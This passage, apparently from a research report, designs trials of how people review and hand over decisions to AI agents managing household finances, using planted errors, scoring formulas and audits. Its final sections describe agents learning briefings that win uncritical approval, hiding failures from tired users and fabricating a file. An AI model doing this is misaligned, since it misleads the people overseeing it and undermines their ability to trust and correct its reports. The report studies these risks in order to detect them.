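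All four benchmarks use single tasks, and Zhang and colleagues gave each run only five minutes. Their simulated user had fixed wishes and was always available. They point out that real people change their minds, go missing and respond to how an agent frames a request. In the HiL-Bench tests, a language model played the human and either supplied the exact missing detail or answered "irrelevant question". Simulated people of this kind cannot show whether a real person would decide well. Similarly, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that one system's benchmarks, simulated users and interviews do not establish that people can keep supervising it for long through frequent approvals.

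### A trial of the whole handover

The missing trial would follow people through a period of delegation and then hand them a decision. Suppose researchers recruit 800 adults and give each a simulated household. An AI agent manages the household's money for twelve weeks, with each week representing a year. Participants approve routine changes on their phones and earn more if the household does well. In the last week the household reaches retirement, and participants must choose an annuity, an invested income or a mixture of the two.

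The researchers would randomly assign handover methods only after the delegation period, so that people in every handover group had delegated in the same way. One group might get a recommendation and an "approve" button. Another might read the one-page briefing, make a provisional choice and explain it in their own words before hearing the recommendation. A further group could manage the household themselves throughout, which would show how much the others had lost by delegating.

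Within each method, half the participants would get a sound recommendation and half would get one with a planted error, to test whether they notice it. For example, the agent might say that an annuity keeps paying a surviving partner when the contract stops at the first death. The error must be serious enough to change the choice, and it must either misstate a fact or contradict an aim the person has already stated. Researchers can't fairly call a recommendation wrong just because they would have preferred to leave a legacy.

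People also need a real chance of finding the planted error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and poor user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, but in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little information. One prompt requested approval to run a routine-looking script without showing the code inside it. If a planted error is hidden that well, missing it isn't evidence that the person was inattentive. The researchers should also rotate several errors, because in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment the share of people who noticed a silent fault varied enormously between tasks.

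A twelve-week trial with play money can't reproduce how much people forget over twelve years of delegation. A longer trial could enrol current users of Muse and Dots and give them a made-up decision every year. This would measure real delegation, but it would take a decade or more, and the people who stayed in the study might be unusually attentive.

### Scoring the decisions

The main score would be

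handover score = share who accept sound advice − share who accept flawed advice

A group scores zero if it approves everything or refuses everything. The score applies to groups because each person makes only one final decision.

| Invented group | Accept sound advice | Accept flawed advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gets a bare recommendation | 80% | 60% | 20 |
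| Gets a good briefing | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Gets an alarming briefing | 55% | 15% | 40 |

The last two groups have the same score, but the alarming briefing makes nearly half of its readers reject good advice. Researchers should therefore publish both acceptance rates with the score.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people can trust a system highly without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. This is a reason to measure appropriate reliance instead of trust, meaning whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. The paper reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found no agreed measure. The methods tested in those studies improved it in seven cases, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six, so even a briefing that looks sensible needs testing.

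Existing data give some idea of what scores to expect. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer and faked videos. When people initially disagreed with an AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, a score of 14. When a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled the disagreement instead, that person sided with the AI 71% of the time if it was right and 53% if it was wrong, a score of 18.

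The scores are close, but across all cases the second procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so siding with it more often increased accuracy. The handover score doesn't depend on how often an agent is right, so it is useful for testing whether people can judge advice but not for deciding whether they should follow it.

### How many people the trial needs

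Suppose 40% of people who get a bare recommendation spot the planted error, and researchers want to detect a rise to 60% with a better briefing. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it exists. The number needed in each group is

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

Here 0.5 is the average of the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take many more people, about 390 per group.

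The 97 people per method include only those who see the flawed recommendation. Another 97 must see a sound one, so each method needs 194 people, and comparing two methods needs 388. Comparing the handover scores requires more people because the researchers have to estimate four acceptance rates. If 80% of people accept sound advice under both methods, and acceptance of flawed advice falls from 60% under one method to 40% under the other, the trial needs about 157 people in each of four groups, or 628 in total. Recruiting 800 would allow for about a fifth to drop out before the final week.

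A person should count as detecting the planted error only if they identify it. Someone who rejects the annuity because all insurers seem crooked has avoided the error without finding it.

### What else to measure

Testing comprehension requires questions with right answers. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73.0% of software practitioners said they fully understood what their agent did, but almost half of the people the researchers interviewed described their understanding as partial or absent. The contrast is a reason not to rely on self-ratings, although the two groups were different people. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested users on which steps and tools an agent had used and whether it had completed its task. In one task, the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as a real location in Europe. A handover trial could similarly include a question about what happens to a partner's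 income after a death.

Researchers could also compare each choice with one the person makes later, without a deadline. A month after the trial, participants would go through the same decision with a human adviser and the original documents, but without the agent's recommendation. If a handover method works, more people should make the same choice again. Some will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, and others will have changed their minds for good reasons, so researchers can't assume the later choice is the right one. If the decision involves a real annuity, participants have to revisit it before the contract becomes binding.

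Regret is harder to interpret. Someone who buys an annuity and learns a year later that she is seriously ill may regret a choice that was sensible at the time. Patient decision aids made no clear difference to regret even though they greatly improved knowledge, so regret may not be sensitive enough to show which handover is better. Asking people whether they would want to make such a decision in the same way again might reveal more about the process.

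The trial must also count the people who never respond. Suppose one method gets replies from half of its participants and scores 40 among them, while another gets replies from 90% and scores 30. If silence counts as not accepting, the first method scores 20 across all participants and the second scores 27, so counting only the people who replied would make the worse method look better.

### Stopping to ask what people know

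Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, tests what people know during a task. In a flight simulator, the experimenter freezes the flight at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the pilot about the aircraft's current state, what it means and what will happen next. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's records. This avoids asking pilots how aware they felt and catches gaps they might later forget or fill in.

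A trial could freeze a handover in the same way, by hiding the briefing partway through and asking the participant questions like these:

| Kind of awareness | Question about the woman's savings |
|---|---|
| Present state | How much could you withdraw this month without a charge? |
| Meaning | Why does that make the annuity harder to pay for? |
| What comes next | What could you still afford in ten years if prices rose by 3% a year? |

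A pilot has to keep much of this in mind, whereas the woman can look up a balance whenever she likes. She should therefore answer once from memory and again with the documents open. If she does badly only from memory, she may know enough to decide. If she also does badly with the documents open, she can't use the briefing. The freezes also interrupt people and hint at what they ought to learn, so some participants should go through the handover without them.

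### Signs of failing review

After release, companies can watch how people review agents' work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several warning signs, but each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What may have gone wrong | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while approvals stay as common | The person has stopped reading | They have learned where to look |
| Refusals become rarer | They approve out of habit | The agent has improved |
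| They ask no more questions when the stakes rise | They no longer notice which decisions matter | The briefing already answers their questions |

An independent audit can help tell these explanations apart. If the woman's refusals fall from 10% to 2% and the auditor finds that the agent's errors have fallen by as much, she may be reviewing well. If the agent still errs in 10% of cases, she is missing most of the errors. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews support using several signs together, because a short instruction can be careless or efficient, and a long exchange can consist of automatic replies.

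Measuring reviews also means monitoring the people who do them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to judge staff, and that a measure stops working once people are judged by it. An employee who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a page open without reading it. For a private principal, the records might reveal early memory loss, which an insurer would pay to know about. The data should stay with her, be deleted after a fixed period, and never be used for marketing or to train an agent to get her approval.

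### Planting errors in real affairs

Planted errors give more direct evidence than reading times. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that employers give people who miss them a break, different duties or retraining.

A private person would see too few planted errors for a precise result. Suppose the woman gets four a year. If she normally catches 80% of errors, the chance that she catches at most one of the four is about 3%. If she normally catches only 30%, the chance is about 65%. Catching one or none would therefore be a good reason to offer her help, but about a third of people who normally catch only 30% would catch two or more and pass.

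Planting errors also means deceiving her about her own money. She might sell an investment in alarm, lose confidence in good advice or feel humiliated. She should agree to such tests in advance, probably at a yearly review, and be able to stop them. The software must block any transaction based on a planted error, and she should learn the truth as soon as she has answered. Nobody should plant errors in an irreversible decision she is actually making, or test her while she is ill or grieving. Agreeing to the tests will make her somewhat more alert, so the results may overstate how well she normally catches errors.

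An independent service should write each planted error, record it before she sees it and reveal it afterwards. The agent should not plant the errors itself, because it might then explain away a real mistake as a test of her. The errors are safest in a decision she knows is imaginary, such as the rehearsal with a made-up annuity offer in autumn 2038, because missing one there does no harm. However, people may take an imaginary offer less seriously.

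### Agents that learn to win a yes

A planted error can also show whether an agent has learned to write briefings that people approve without thinking. Suppose the agent's recommendations are right 90% of the time and its developer compares two styles of briefing.

| Invented briefing style | Accept sound advice | Accept flawed advice | Overall approval | Handover score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 40% | 76% | 40 |
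| Smooth | 95% | 85% | 94% | 10 |

Training on approval would favour the smooth style, although people who read it are much worse at telling good advice from bad. The developer could reply that the smooth style leads to fewer mistakes overall, 13 in every 100 decisions compared with 22, because people reject good advice less often. That is a fair defence if both kinds of mistake cost the same. But if buying a bad annuity costs ten times as much as rejecting a sound one, the candid style does less harm.

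Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent may learn which failures its user is unlikely to inspect, then choose explanations or timing that hide them. They cite evidence that some agents already conceal failures, for instance by fabricating a file. To detect this, they suggest tracking whether an agent's summaries become more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, and giving agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they admit that they can't. They would use people's approvals to train agents only after checking those approvals against independent measures of how well people were reviewing.

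The training in Trinh and colleagues' study is a better model because it rewarded questions that addressed a real gap, regardless of what the user thought of the agent. A developer could similarly reward briefings that help people catch planted errors. But the agent might learn to make flawed recommendations sound suspicious, which would raise its score without making people better at catching its real mistakes. To prevent that, someone independent should insert the errors after the agent has written the briefing, and the final test should use kinds of error that never appeared in training.
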